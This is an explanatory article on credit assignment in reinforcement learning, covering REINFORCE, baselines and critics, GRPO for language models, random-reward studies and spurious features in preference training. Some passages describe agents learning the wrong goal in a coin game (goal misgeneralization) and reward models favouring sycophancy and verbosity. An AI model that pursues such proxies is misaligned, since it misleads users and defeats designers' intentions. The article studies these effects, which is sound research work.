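# Credit assignment in reward-driven learning and the problem of spurious features

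## What credit assignment is and what makes a feature spurious

Credit assignment is the problem of using feedback on overall performance to change the particular parts of a strategy that produced that performance. It arises whenever a single evaluation covers many decisions. It is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical reward rather than from examples of correct behaviour.

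The program, or agent, observes a situation, takes an action, receives a reward and then observes the situation that follows. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, an arithmetic function whose output depends on many numbers, called weights, that learning adjusts. The network takes in a description of the situation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and outputs a probability for each available action.

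An episode is a stretch of interaction with a definite end, such as a single game. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

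A gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which some quantity, such as the probability of an action, would change if that weight alone rose slightly. A training step changes every weight slightly in the direction the gradient indicates. A feature is any property of the situation that the network can respond to, such as a coin on the screen, the distance to a wall, or a patch of yellow. The weights determine how strongly each feature pushes the policy towards each action.

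### Which decision, and which part of the learner

Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) gave the credit assignment problem its standard statement. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, but the result depends on a vast number of internal decisions, so "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" One answer is to divide the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth. Minsky thought this works only when the decisions are largely independent, and that machines that divide credit this way are therefore weak at solving problems.

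Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Friedberg for writing other programs. It generated random sequences of 64 instructions for a simple simulated computer, ran them on tasks such as computing the AND of two bits, and after each success made the same instructions more likely to appear in the same places again. The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed much of the trouble to credit assignment. A single instruction has little merit by itself, so credit for a working program can only go to a group of instructions that work together, such as a subroutine.

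Businesses face the same difficulty. *The Credit Assignment Problem* gives the example of a company that makes a profit of 100,000 in a quarter, whose board wonders whether to reward the chief executive. The profit may be due more to a product launch two years ago than to last month's price cut, or more to the designers than to the sales staff. It may also be due to an economic upturn rather than anyone's decisions. Companies manage because they know a good deal about how they work. They can break a poor result down into low sales or high production costs, and trace a faulty product back along the production line. A learner that receives only the profit figure lacks the knowledge to do this.

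That example involves two different problems. Temporal credit assignment means working out which earlier actions were responsible for a later reward. Structural credit assignment means working out which weights, features or internal computations were responsible for an action or its result. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, treats them as distinct subproblems, and much of the literature covers only one. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collect half a dozen later paraphrases of Minsky's question. Nearly all of these concern the influence of past actions on later outcomes, and the survey excludes the credit due to individual network parameters. "Credit assignment" without an adjective usually means the temporal kind. "Structural" also has a second use: Agogino,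 in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, applies it to working out how much each agent in a team contributed. For features, the relevant sense is structural credit assignment within a single learner.

In a neural network, the output of an early node affects everything downstream of it. Gupta, Mihucz and colleagues, in *Structural Credit Assignment in Neural Networks using Reinforcement Learning*, describe structural credit assignment as adjusting the weights behind that node so that the final output would have been better. The most widely used method is backpropagation, which works backwards from the output and computes the gradient for every weight. The gradients show how much each weight influenced the output, but not whether the feature behind the weight had anything to do with the reward.

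### Relevant and spurious features

Correlation cannot answer that question, because a feature may accompany reward in every episode without contributing to it. The usual remedy is to consider what would happen under an intervention. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) argue that credit for an action must reflect its causal effect, which is found by comparing an episode's actual outcome with the outcome if that action had been different and all other factors, including chance events, had stayed the same.

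The same test applies to features. A feature is relevant if changing it, and nothing else about the situation, changes the true value of any available action. A feature is spurious if it correlates with reward in training but changing it alone leaves those values the same. An action's true value is the expected return from taking it and then acting as well as possible, which textbooks write as Q\*(s, a) for an action a in a situation s.

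CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is an example. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which provides the only reward. The coin is therefore always at the end of the level. In a hypothetical version, the coin and the end of the level can be moved independently. If the agent is on flat, empty ground five steps from a coin worth 10, and γ is 0.99, a step towards the coin has a value of 10 × 0.99⁵, or 9.51. A step away from the coin adds two moves, so its value is 10 × 0.99⁷, or 9.32.

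| Coin lies to the | Level ends to the | Value of a step right | Value of a step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 9.51 | 9.32 |
| right | left | 9.51 | 9.32 |
| left | right | 9.32 | 9.51 |
| left | left | 9.32 | 9.51 |

Moving the coin swaps the two values, while moving the end of the level changes neither, so the coin's position is relevant and the end's position is spurious. However, training contains only situations like those in the top row.

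Without the condition about playing as well as possible afterwards, the test for relevance would be circular, since a feature could count as relevant purely because the agent relies on it. For example, an agent that always runs to the end of the level may miss the coin if somebody moves the end, and its return would then change. Measured against that agent's habits, the end of the level would count as relevant.

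Relevance also depends on what the designers meant to reward. If they had meant to reward the agent for reaching the end, the relevant and spurious features would swap labels, although every training screen and every reward would be the same. Nobody could tell from the training record alone which feature was spurious. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes this as underspecification of the mapping from state to reward.

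The division between relevant and spurious features is not always clean. Langosco and colleagues also built a game in which keys open chests and only opening chests gives reward. While the agent has fewer keys than there are chests left to open, a key within reach makes walking towards it more valuable. Once the agent has enough keys, another one is worth nothing. A key is therefore relevant in some situations and not in others, so a learner that collects keys wherever it finds them has overgeneralized something that was true of its training levels.

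An experimenter can test whether a feature is relevant to the task by changing it and checking whether the true value changes. The same kind of intervention can show whether the learner relies on the feature, if the experimenter checks the policy's choices or value estimates instead. Problems arise when the two results differ.

### Crediting the action and crediting the feature

In the ordinary coin levels, moving right caused the reward, since an agent that stood still would have collected nothing. An accurate method of temporal credit assignment could also give credit to a jump over a pit but not to a jump on level ground. Suppose a method assigned credit correctly to every action in every training episode.

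Even perfect credit assignment could not distinguish "go to the coin" from "go to the end", because both prescribe the same actions in every one of those levels and so earn the same returns. The reward supports moving right when both features are present, but it carries no information about which feature the policy should follow.

A policy with just two weights is enough to show this. Let *c* be 1 when the coin is to the right and −1 when it is to the left, and let *e* do the same for the end of the level. The policy's preference for moving right over moving left is

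preference = w₁*c* + w₂*e*

In training *c* and *e* both equal 1, so the preference is w₁ + w₂. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give a preference of 2, so the three policies behave identically and earn the same rewards. If the coin is moved to the left while the end stays on the right, the preferences become −2, 2 and 0. The first policy moves towards the coin, the second moves away from it, and the third has no preference. Training on a thousand more levels of the original kind would make the estimate of w₁ + w₂ less noisy but would not determine how the sum divides between the two weights.

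The reward fits both solutions equally well, so something else must determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues point to inductive biases, the tendencies of a given network and training method to reach some solutions more readily than others. In their version of the game, the trained agents learned the wrong solution. When the coin wasn't at the end, they generally ignored it and went to the end anyway.

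For AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, this means that a system can earn perfect reward from a correct reward function throughout training and still learn the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when the system then competently pursues that wrong goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced their finding in the coin game.

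### Learning with and without a model

Learners also differ in what they try to learn from experience. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes model-free methods, which try to learn the best policy without explicitly modelling the environment, from model-based methods, which first learn a model of the environment and then derive a policy from it. The model typically includes the probability of each next situation, given the present one and an action, and the expected reward. In the coin game, a model-based learner would learn where a jump lands and how much reward touching a coin gives, and could then plan a route. A model-free learner might learn only that jumping at a particular spot tends to precede reward. This avoids the work of modelling, but the learner may need far more practice because it has no learned model to predict the consequences of a move.

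A learner with a model of its environment still can't tell whether the coin or the end of the level produces the reward, because it has to estimate the reward part of the model from the same episodes. "Touching the coin gives reward" fits those episodes no better than "reaching the end gives reward". A planner can use the model to consider a level where the coin and the end are in different places, but the reward it predicts there will depend on which rule it happened to learn.

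"Model-free" also promises slightly more than it delivers. Many model-free learners keep a value function, an estimate of the return to expect from each situation. A common way to train it, temporal-difference learning, adjusts the estimate V after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next situation and η is a small step size. Suppose the estimate for the present situation is 6, the step brings no reward, and the estimate for the next situation is 8. With γ at 0.99 and η at 0.1, the present estimate rises to about 6.19. The quantity in brackets is a forecast error. *The Credit Assignment Problem* makes this point about the critic, the component of some model-free learners that estimates value. The critic learns to predict even though it isn't trained to anticipate what the agent will see next, and the essay uses this to argue that model-free learning does rely on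 models.

Such forecasts help a great deal with assigning credit over time. If expected value rises just after an action, the learner can credit the action without waiting for the episode to finish. Forecasts help much less with assigning credit to features. A forecast of 9.5 near the end of a level is accurate throughout training whether the network computes it from the coin or from the wall behind the coin, so the prediction error doesn't favor either feature.

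## How one reward changes many weights

In the simplest way to learn from reward, the agent tries actions at random without forecasting the reward. If the episode went well, it makes all the actions it took more likely, and if the episode went badly, it makes them less likely. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, formalized this idea as the REINFORCE algorithm and proved that, on average, it moves the weights in the direction that increases expected reward. REINFORCE is a policy-gradient method, as are many of the algorithms that train language models to reason.

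### Deriving the update

Take a single decision first. The policy chooses action a with probability π(a), and that action earns reward R(a). The expected reward is

J = Σ π(a) R(a)

where the sum runs over all the available actions. The weights influence J only through the probabilities, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a)

The learner can't compute this sum, because it sees the reward only for the action it took. A piece of calculus gets around the difficulty. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a), and

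∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a)

Each term now carries a factor π(a), the probability that the policy takes that action. The sum is therefore the average of R ∇log π over the actions the policy samples. A learner that takes one action and computes R ∇log π for it has an unbiased estimate of the gradient, meaning that a single estimate may be far off but the average over all possible samples equals the gradient.

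The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their gradients add up to 0, and the average of ∇log π is 0 as well. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward therefore leaves the average unchanged. The update for each weight w becomes

Δw = η(R − b) ∇log π(a)

where η is the step size. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the action taken.

An episode contains many actions. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of all the actions and of everything the environment did in between, such as where a jump landed. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on the weights, so they drop out, and the learner needs no model of the environment:

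Δw = η(R − b) [∇log π(a₁|s₁) + … + ∇log π(a_T|s_T)]

The same number, R − b, multiplies every term in the brackets, so after a good episode the update makes every action in it more likely, including the useless and harmful ones. Williams found the episodic version especially slow in simulations and thought this unsurprising, because the method works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

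The credit is still right on average. If an action has no effect on the reward, the reward minus the baseline (R − b) is just as likely to be high when the agent takes that action as when it takes the alternative, so credit from some episodes cancels blame from others. An action that helps goes with higher rewards more often than its alternative, so its credit accumulates. The cancellation only works if the useless action is independent of the reward. If a feature accompanies reward in every episode, each update pushes its weights in the same direction, and training on more episodes does not remove the effect.

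### A thousand decisions

An artificial example shows how fast the noise cancels. Suppose an episode consists of 1,000 yes/no decisions, each with its own weight w and a probability of yes p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). For each decision, ∇log π is y − p, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If all the weights start at 0, then p is 1/2, and the gradient is +1/2 after a yes and −1/2 after a no. Only one decision affects the reward, which is 1 if the agent chooses yes there and 0 if it chooses no. The baseline is 1/2.

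For the decision that matters, a yes gives (1 − 1/2) × 1/2 and a no gives (0 − 1/2) × (−1/2). Both equal +1/4, so this weight's gradient is +1/4 in every episode. Each of the other weights gets +1/4 or −1/4 at random. If the learner adds up these gradients over N episodes before changing the policy, the relevant weight's total is N/4, while the other totals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √N/4. Another weight can match the relevant one only if all N of its gradients are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 2ᴺ.

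| Episodes | Total for the weight that matters | Standard deviation of the others | Other weights expected to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 500 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 25 | 2.5 | 0 |

Ten to fifteen episodes are thus enough to single out one decision in a thousand, even though each update makes 1,000 changes of equal size, 999 of which are noise.

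The result depends heavily on the size of the effect. Suppose that choosing yes at the relevant decision gives a 50.5% chance of success and choosing no gives 49.5%. The weight then changes by +1/4 in 50.5% of episodes and −1/4 in the rest, so its average gain is only 1/400. After N episodes its expected total is N/400 and the standard deviation is about √N/4, a ratio of √N/100. The largest of 999 random totals is usually a little over three standard deviations above zero. The relevant weight needs roughly 100,000 episodes to match that total, and about 250,000 to exceed it reliably. An effect 100 times smaller takes 100², or 10,000, times as many episodes.

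Real networks are also harder because their decisions share weights. If a single weight pushed all 1,000 decisions towards yes, it would receive the noise from the 999 useless ones. In the original example, its average gain would still be 1/4 per episode, but with a standard deviation of about 7.9, so it would take about 1,000 episodes for the average total gain to equal its standard deviation. Doubling the number of useless decisions doubles the number of episodes needed with a shared weight, but adds only about one episode with separate weights.

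An agent also changes its policy as it learns, so early bad luck can become permanent. Once the probability of an action is close to 0, the agent hardly ever tries it again and is unlikely to discover that avoiding it was a mistake. Williams pointed out that a simple two-action version of the algorithm always settles on one action, and sometimes on the worse one, even though its updates always favour the better one on average.

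### Baselines, discounting and critics

Using a baseline is the simplest way to reduce the noise. Without it, the learner in the original 1,000-decision example would change its weights only after a success, and the random steps would have twice the variance. The noise is far worse when rewards are far from zero. If 100 were added to every reward, so that failure earned 100 and success 101, each useless weight would move by about 50 per episode, while the relevant one would still gain only 1/4 on average. The learner would need about 40,000 episodes for the gain to match the noise. A baseline of 100.5 restores the original figures exactly. In practice, a running average of recent rewards can serve as the baseline. Williams's theorem gives no reason to prefer one baseline to another, but his experiments convinced him that an adaptive one could greatly speed up learning.

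A learned critic, which forecasts the return from each situation, is a better baseline than a single average. An agent that starts on an easy level will do well whatever it does, and the critic's forecast already accounts for this. Subtracting the forecast V(s) from the return leaves an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same situation. If the critic is used only as a baseline, its errors leave more noise in the estimate but add no bias, because the forecast doesn't depend on the action.

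A forecast made at the time of an action can't remove the effect of later luck. *Is temporal discounting all you need?* (2022) gives the example of a student who wants a rewarding week and has a quiz on Friday. The decision to study affects the quiz score, but if the student credits studying with all the rewards of the rest of the week, the sum also includes how good Thursday's dinner was. Rewards that came before an action are easy to exclude without adding bias, since the action can't have caused them, but irrelevant rewards that come afterwards are harder to exclude.

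Discounting treats closeness in time as a sign of causal relevance. This works well in games where the consequences of a move follow within seconds. It fails in the umbrella problem, a small diagnostic task from *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019). As Arumugam and Griffiths describe it in *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, the agent sees a weather forecast, chooses whether to take an umbrella, and then makes a long series of decisions that change nothing. At the end it may rain, and the agent gets a positive reward if it has the umbrella and a negative one if it doesn't.

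With a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 steps in between, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.37 at the moment of the umbrella decision. With 1,000 steps, it is worth 0.00004. The last move before the rain gets nearly full credit, even though it has no effect on the reward. If the designers care about the undiscounted reward, discounting introduces bias as well as noise, because it changes which policy is best. For example, if picking up the umbrella reduced the reward by 0.001, an agent trained with this discount factor on the 1,000-step version would maximize its discounted reward by leaving the umbrella at home.

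Temporal-difference learning removes noise in a different way. A policy-gradient learner can replace R − b with the critic's forecast error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), so that the credit no longer includes all the luck in the rest of the episode. But errors in the critic then become errors in the credit. If the critic ignores whether the agent is carrying an umbrella, its forecast is the same either way, so the umbrella decision gets no credit. Running more episodes with the same critic won't fix this.

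Even a critic that registers the umbrella learns slowly here. If it keeps a separate forecast for every situation and updates each one as the agent passes through, information about the final reward moves back at most one step per episode, so in the 100-step version it doesn't reach the umbrella decision for about 100 episodes. Eligibility traces speed this up by also applying each forecast error to earlier situations, with a smaller share for those further back. Arumugam and Griffiths object that temporal-difference learning and eligibility traces both follow the fallacy *post hoc, ergo propter hoc*, "after it, therefore because of it", since they assign credit by recency.

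Plain REINFORCE without discounting does not favor recent actions. It treats the umbrella decision like any other, wherever it comes in the sequence, but its learning signal is noisier as a result. If each of 100 intermediate steps also gave a reward of +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin, the tosses alone would make the return vary by about 10. An agent can avoid much of this trade-off if it can estimate each action's causal contribution, which is the aim of the methods under "Estimating which actions caused the reward".

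### What backpropagation contributes

Williams first applied REINFORCE to networks in which every unit, including those deep inside, switched on or off at random. Like each of the 1,000 decisions, each unit had only the reward as feedback. The algorithm measures how a unit's random variations correlate with reward, and it does not use any knowledge of how the units connect to each other.

Backpropagation puts that knowledge to use. If only the final choice of action is random and the inner units are deterministic, the chain rule of calculus gives the exact effect of every weight on the log-probability of the chosen action. No trial and error is necessary inside the network. For a single yes/no output, the update for a weight on one of its inputs x is

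Δw = η(r − b)(y − p)x

If the network gave yes a probability of 0.8 and the agent chose yes, then y − p is 0.2. A weight whose input was 1 changes by 0.2η(r − b), and a weight whose input was 0 doesn't change. The same calculation continues back through the layers to the earlier weights.

The factor r − b comes from outside the network, and backpropagation only passes it on. In an episode of 100 moves, backpropagation computes a gradient for each move, and the basic update multiplies all 100 gradients by the same r − b. If move 7 won the game and move 70 nearly lost it, the gradients contain no information about that, even though they are exact.

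### One reward for thousands of tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the situation is the prompt plus the text so far. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a common way to train models on mathematics and programming. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

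A popular algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It does without a critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 16, and each answer gets the advantage

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87, so rare successes count for more. If all 16 get the same reward, none of them produces an update. Every token in an answer receives the advantage of the whole answer (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Exploration vs Exploitation*), so a correct line of algebra in a failed solution gets the same negative advantage as the mistake that made the answer wrong.

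The number of tokens that share one reward has grown quickly. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of work up to July 2026, Zhang (2026) puts a solution to a school-level word problem at about 500 tokens and one to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Agents that use tools take 10 to 100 or more turns and routinely produce 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software-engineering setup, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Zhang considers uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter episodes but becomes less informative as they lengthen, because one bad tool call on the third turn leads to dozens of sound later actions being penalized as much as the bad call itself.

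A reward that only marks a result as right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss, and it carries that much only when success and failure are equally likely. A model that succeeds 5% of the time gets an average of about 0.29 bits per attempt. For the 23,000-token solution, the reward provides at most one bit for all 23,000 choices combined.

The same arithmetic explains the results for the 1,000 decisions. Picking one out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, so at one bit per episode no method could reliably do it in fewer than about 10 episodes, and REINFORCE needs 10 to 15. When the decision shifts the chance of success by one percentage point, each reward carries only about 0.00007 bits about which decision matters, so 10 bits take about 140,000 episodes. Learning is therefore slow more because of the feedback than because of the algorithm, and a learner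 can avoid this only with another source of information, such as prior knowledge or rewards for intermediate steps.

Arumugam and Griffiths propose measuring credit assignment in bits. They would calculate how much information each step carries about the return, and compare the result for the learner's policy with that for the best policy. But information doesn't always divide neatly among steps, because two steps may carry the same information or carry it only in combination. For example, a door may open only if the agent picked both the right key and the right lock.

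### When the rewards are random

A model's score on a mathematics test can rise after training on coin-toss rewards. If noise cancels, the model should only drift, because the reward has nothing to do with the answer and the average update is zero. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics that originally solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. They call a reward spurious if it has little or nothing to do with correctness, which is different from a spurious feature. Random rewards added 21.4 percentage points to the score, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding only certain wrong answers added 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer in a box added 13.8.

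GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so it penalizes answers that score below the average. If most of the model's answers are right, then most of the rewarded ones are right, but so are most of the penalized ones. The high share of right answers among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain the effect.

Other models mostly did not improve. Shao and colleagues traced the difference to a behavior they call code reasoning, in which a model writes Python code as part of its solution and predicts the code's output without running it.

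| Model | MATH-500 score before training | Answers containing Python | Change in score when made to start with Python | Effect of random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 65.0% | +15.0 points | +21.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 53.6% | +24.2 points | gain, but only after about 100 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 92.2% | −19.4 points | less clear than with the other rewards |
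| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | none | −1.2 points | roughly flat |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | 98.0% | −2.8 points | roughly flat |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | none | −21.6 points | little change or a decline |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Prompting the model to use Python raised its score without further training, which is good evidence that writing code itself helps.

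Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain how a random reward could strengthen a habit. Clipping is a safeguard that GRPO takes from earlier algorithms. GRPO makes several updates from the same batch of answers. Once a token's probability has risen more than 20% above its value at the start of the batch, clipping stops rewards from raising it further, but penalties can still lower it. The reverse applies once the probability has fallen more than 20% below that value.

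*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows with a worked example why clipping favours what the model already tends to write. If a token starts with a probability of 0.5, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the two limits balance. If it starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. The upper limit therefore never pushes this token's probability down, but the lower limit still pushes it up, so likely tokens become more likely even when the rewards are pure noise. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, the gain was no longer reliable. Some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed.

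Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but think it amplified memorized answers more than a way of reasoning. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model reproduced the rest of any problem from a benchmark newer than the models. Qwen's training data therefore probably contained the MATH-500 problems, which researchers call contamination.

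Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily. With random rewards, its training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and with inverted rewards, its performance collapsed. These problems also differ from MATH-500 in that they are long calculations with decimal answers and needed a graded reward. But Shao and colleagues' own tests showed a similar pattern. On the 2024 AIME problems, random rewards added 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

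Another part of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format considerably lowered the Qwen base models' scores. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement during training only brought it back to its score without that format.

Chen and colleagues dispute both the clipping and the contamination accounts. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. The correction could still matter, because under random rewards the larger part averages out to roughly zero, while the correction keeps pushing in one direction. By the arithmetic of the 1,000 decisions, the total effect of a steady push one seventeenth the size of the noise matches that of the noise after about 300 updates. Their experiments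 are stronger evidence against the clipping account, because runs without clipping often improved and some runs with clipping got worse.

Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen family. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of unclipped training on random rewards, before its updates grew out of control at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may well be contaminated, did not make similar gains. They conclude that the gains depend on how strong the model already is on the problems. To explain this, they calculate how much useful signal random labels destroy, and find that the expected loss equals all the signal that correct labels would have given. The variation around that loss is smaller when most answers are right, which can explain why strong models have steadier training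 curves, but not why their scores should go up.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause as an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. REINFORCE updates cancel on average, but clipping or chance in a single run can still leave a net change. A rise in a test score is therefore weak evidence that a reward has credited the right tokens. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues say that Qwen models can make large gains without any real improvement in capability. They originally advised testing new rewards on several model families and comparing them with random rewards.

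## Why features that only accompany success gain weight

REINFORCE's updates for useless actions cancel out, but its updates for a feature that tends to be present when the agent succeeds do not, because most of them change the feature's weight in the same direction.

The two-weight policy for the coin game gives an example. Suppose the designers place the coin on the same side as the end of the level in only some of the training levels. As before, each input is 1 for right and −1 for left. Both weights start at 0, so the agent moves right half the time. For simplicity, an episode is a single move, which earns a reward of 1 if it is towards the coin and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is 1/2.

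The update for a weight with input x is η(r − b)(y − p)x, where y is 1 for a move to the right. When the coin is on the right, (r − b)(y − p) is 1/4 whether the move is right (1/2 × 1/2) or left (−1/2 × −1/2). When the coin is on the left, it is −1/4 for either move. The coin's weight therefore gains η/4 in every episode. The end's weight gains η/4 when the coin and the end are on the same side and loses η/4 when they are on opposite sides.

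If the learner adds up 100 of these updates before changing the policy, the coin's total is 25. If the end of the level agrees with the coin in half the levels, the end's total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.5. If they agree in 90% of levels, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The end of the level does not affect the reward in either case.

If the learner keeps following the average update, the weight on the end rises to about 1.3 and then falls back towards 1.1, while the weight on the coin keeps growing. By the time the coin's weight reaches 2, the policy moves towards the coin 96% of the time when the two features agree and 69% of the time when they don't. The spurious weight later becomes harmless because the coin always determines the reward and the policy's input includes the coin's exact position. Neither condition usually holds for a learner trained on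 human judgements.

### Preference training as a regression

No program can check whether an essay or a piece of advice is good, so developers use human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A network called a reward model learns to give the preferred responses higher scores, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

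Preferred responses share features other than quality. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the features that correlate with people's choices and that reward models therefore rely on. Some correlations come from who is asking. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained without information about the users may learn to score jargon highly for everyone.

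Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out what DPO does to such features in a simplified language model, whose score for a response is a weighted sum of features. For each pair, let d be the list of differences between the two responses, the preferred one minus the rejected one. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(β θ·d), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

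Here θ is the change in the weights from the starting model, θ·d is the sum of each weight change times the corresponding feature difference, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. A reward model with a linear score has the same loss with β equal to 1 and a starting point of zero, so the results also apply to it.

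The gradient of the loss is −β(1 − σ(βθ·d))d. The factor 1 − σ is the probability the model gives to the wrong choice. At the start θ is 0 and this factor is 1/2 for every pair, so the average gradient is −(β/2)μ, where μ is the average of d. The first training step therefore moves each weight by ηβ/2 times the mean difference in its feature. If preferred responses are longer on average, length gains weight in that first step, regardless of why they are longer.

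As the weights grow, the model becomes surer of the right choice and the factor shrinks. For small scores, 1 − σ(z) is close to 1/2 − z/4, an approximation that is off by less than 0.02 when z is between −1 and 1. Substituting it gives an average gradient of

−(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ

where Σ is the table of average products of the differences, one entry for each pair of features. Training comes to rest where the gradient is zero:

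Σθ = (2/β)μ

### Where two weights settle

Take one relevant feature and one spurious feature, scaled so that the average squared difference in each is 1. Let ρ be the average product of the two differences. It serves as their correlation here, although strictly a correlation would subtract the means first. The equation for the resting point becomes two equations,

θc + ρθs = (2/β)μc and ρθc + θs = (2/β)μs

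with the solution

θc = (2/β)(μc − ρμs)/(1 − ρ²)

θs = (2/β)(μs − ρμc)/(1 − ρ²)

The numerator for the spurious weight is the mean difference in the spurious feature minus the part that the relevant feature accounts for, which is 0.3 when μc = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5.

| Mean spurious difference μs | First step: spurious change as a share of relevant change | Final relevant weight (× 2/β) | Final spurious weight (× 2/β) |
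|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.67 | −0.13 |

The first step credits the spurious feature in all three rows. Later steps remove the credit that the relevant feature can explain, which may be all of the initial credit or more.

Moya and colleagues prove that the final spurious weight is "generically" nonzero whenever the spurious feature has a nonzero mean difference or correlates with the relevant one. "Generically" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible values of μ and Σ. With two features, the weight is zero only on the line μs = ρμc, and values picked at random would almost never fall on it.

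Preference data aren't picked at random, though, and they can fall exactly on that line simply because people judge by the relevant feature and ignore the spurious one. The spurious difference then averages ρ times the relevant difference (exactly so if the features are jointly normal), which is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. This is awkward for the theorem because Moya and colleagues assume that changing only the spurious features would not change people's preferences. If preferences also follow the logistic rule and the learner can see the relevant features, the best-fitting weights are the true ones, with zeros for everything spurious, so a lasting spurious weight needs some further cause.

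One possible cause is that people do respond to the spurious feature. Another is that the learner measures the relevant feature imperfectly. Suppose people judge by the relevant feature alone, as in the middle row, but the learner's measurement of it contains as much noise as signal. After rescaling that measurement to unit size, its mean difference drops from 0.6 to 0.42 and its correlation with the spurious feature from 0.5 to 0.35. The spurious weight rises from 0 to 0.17 because the spurious feature carries information about quality that the noisy measurement lacks. If the only goal is to predict the next preference, using the spurious feature is correct.

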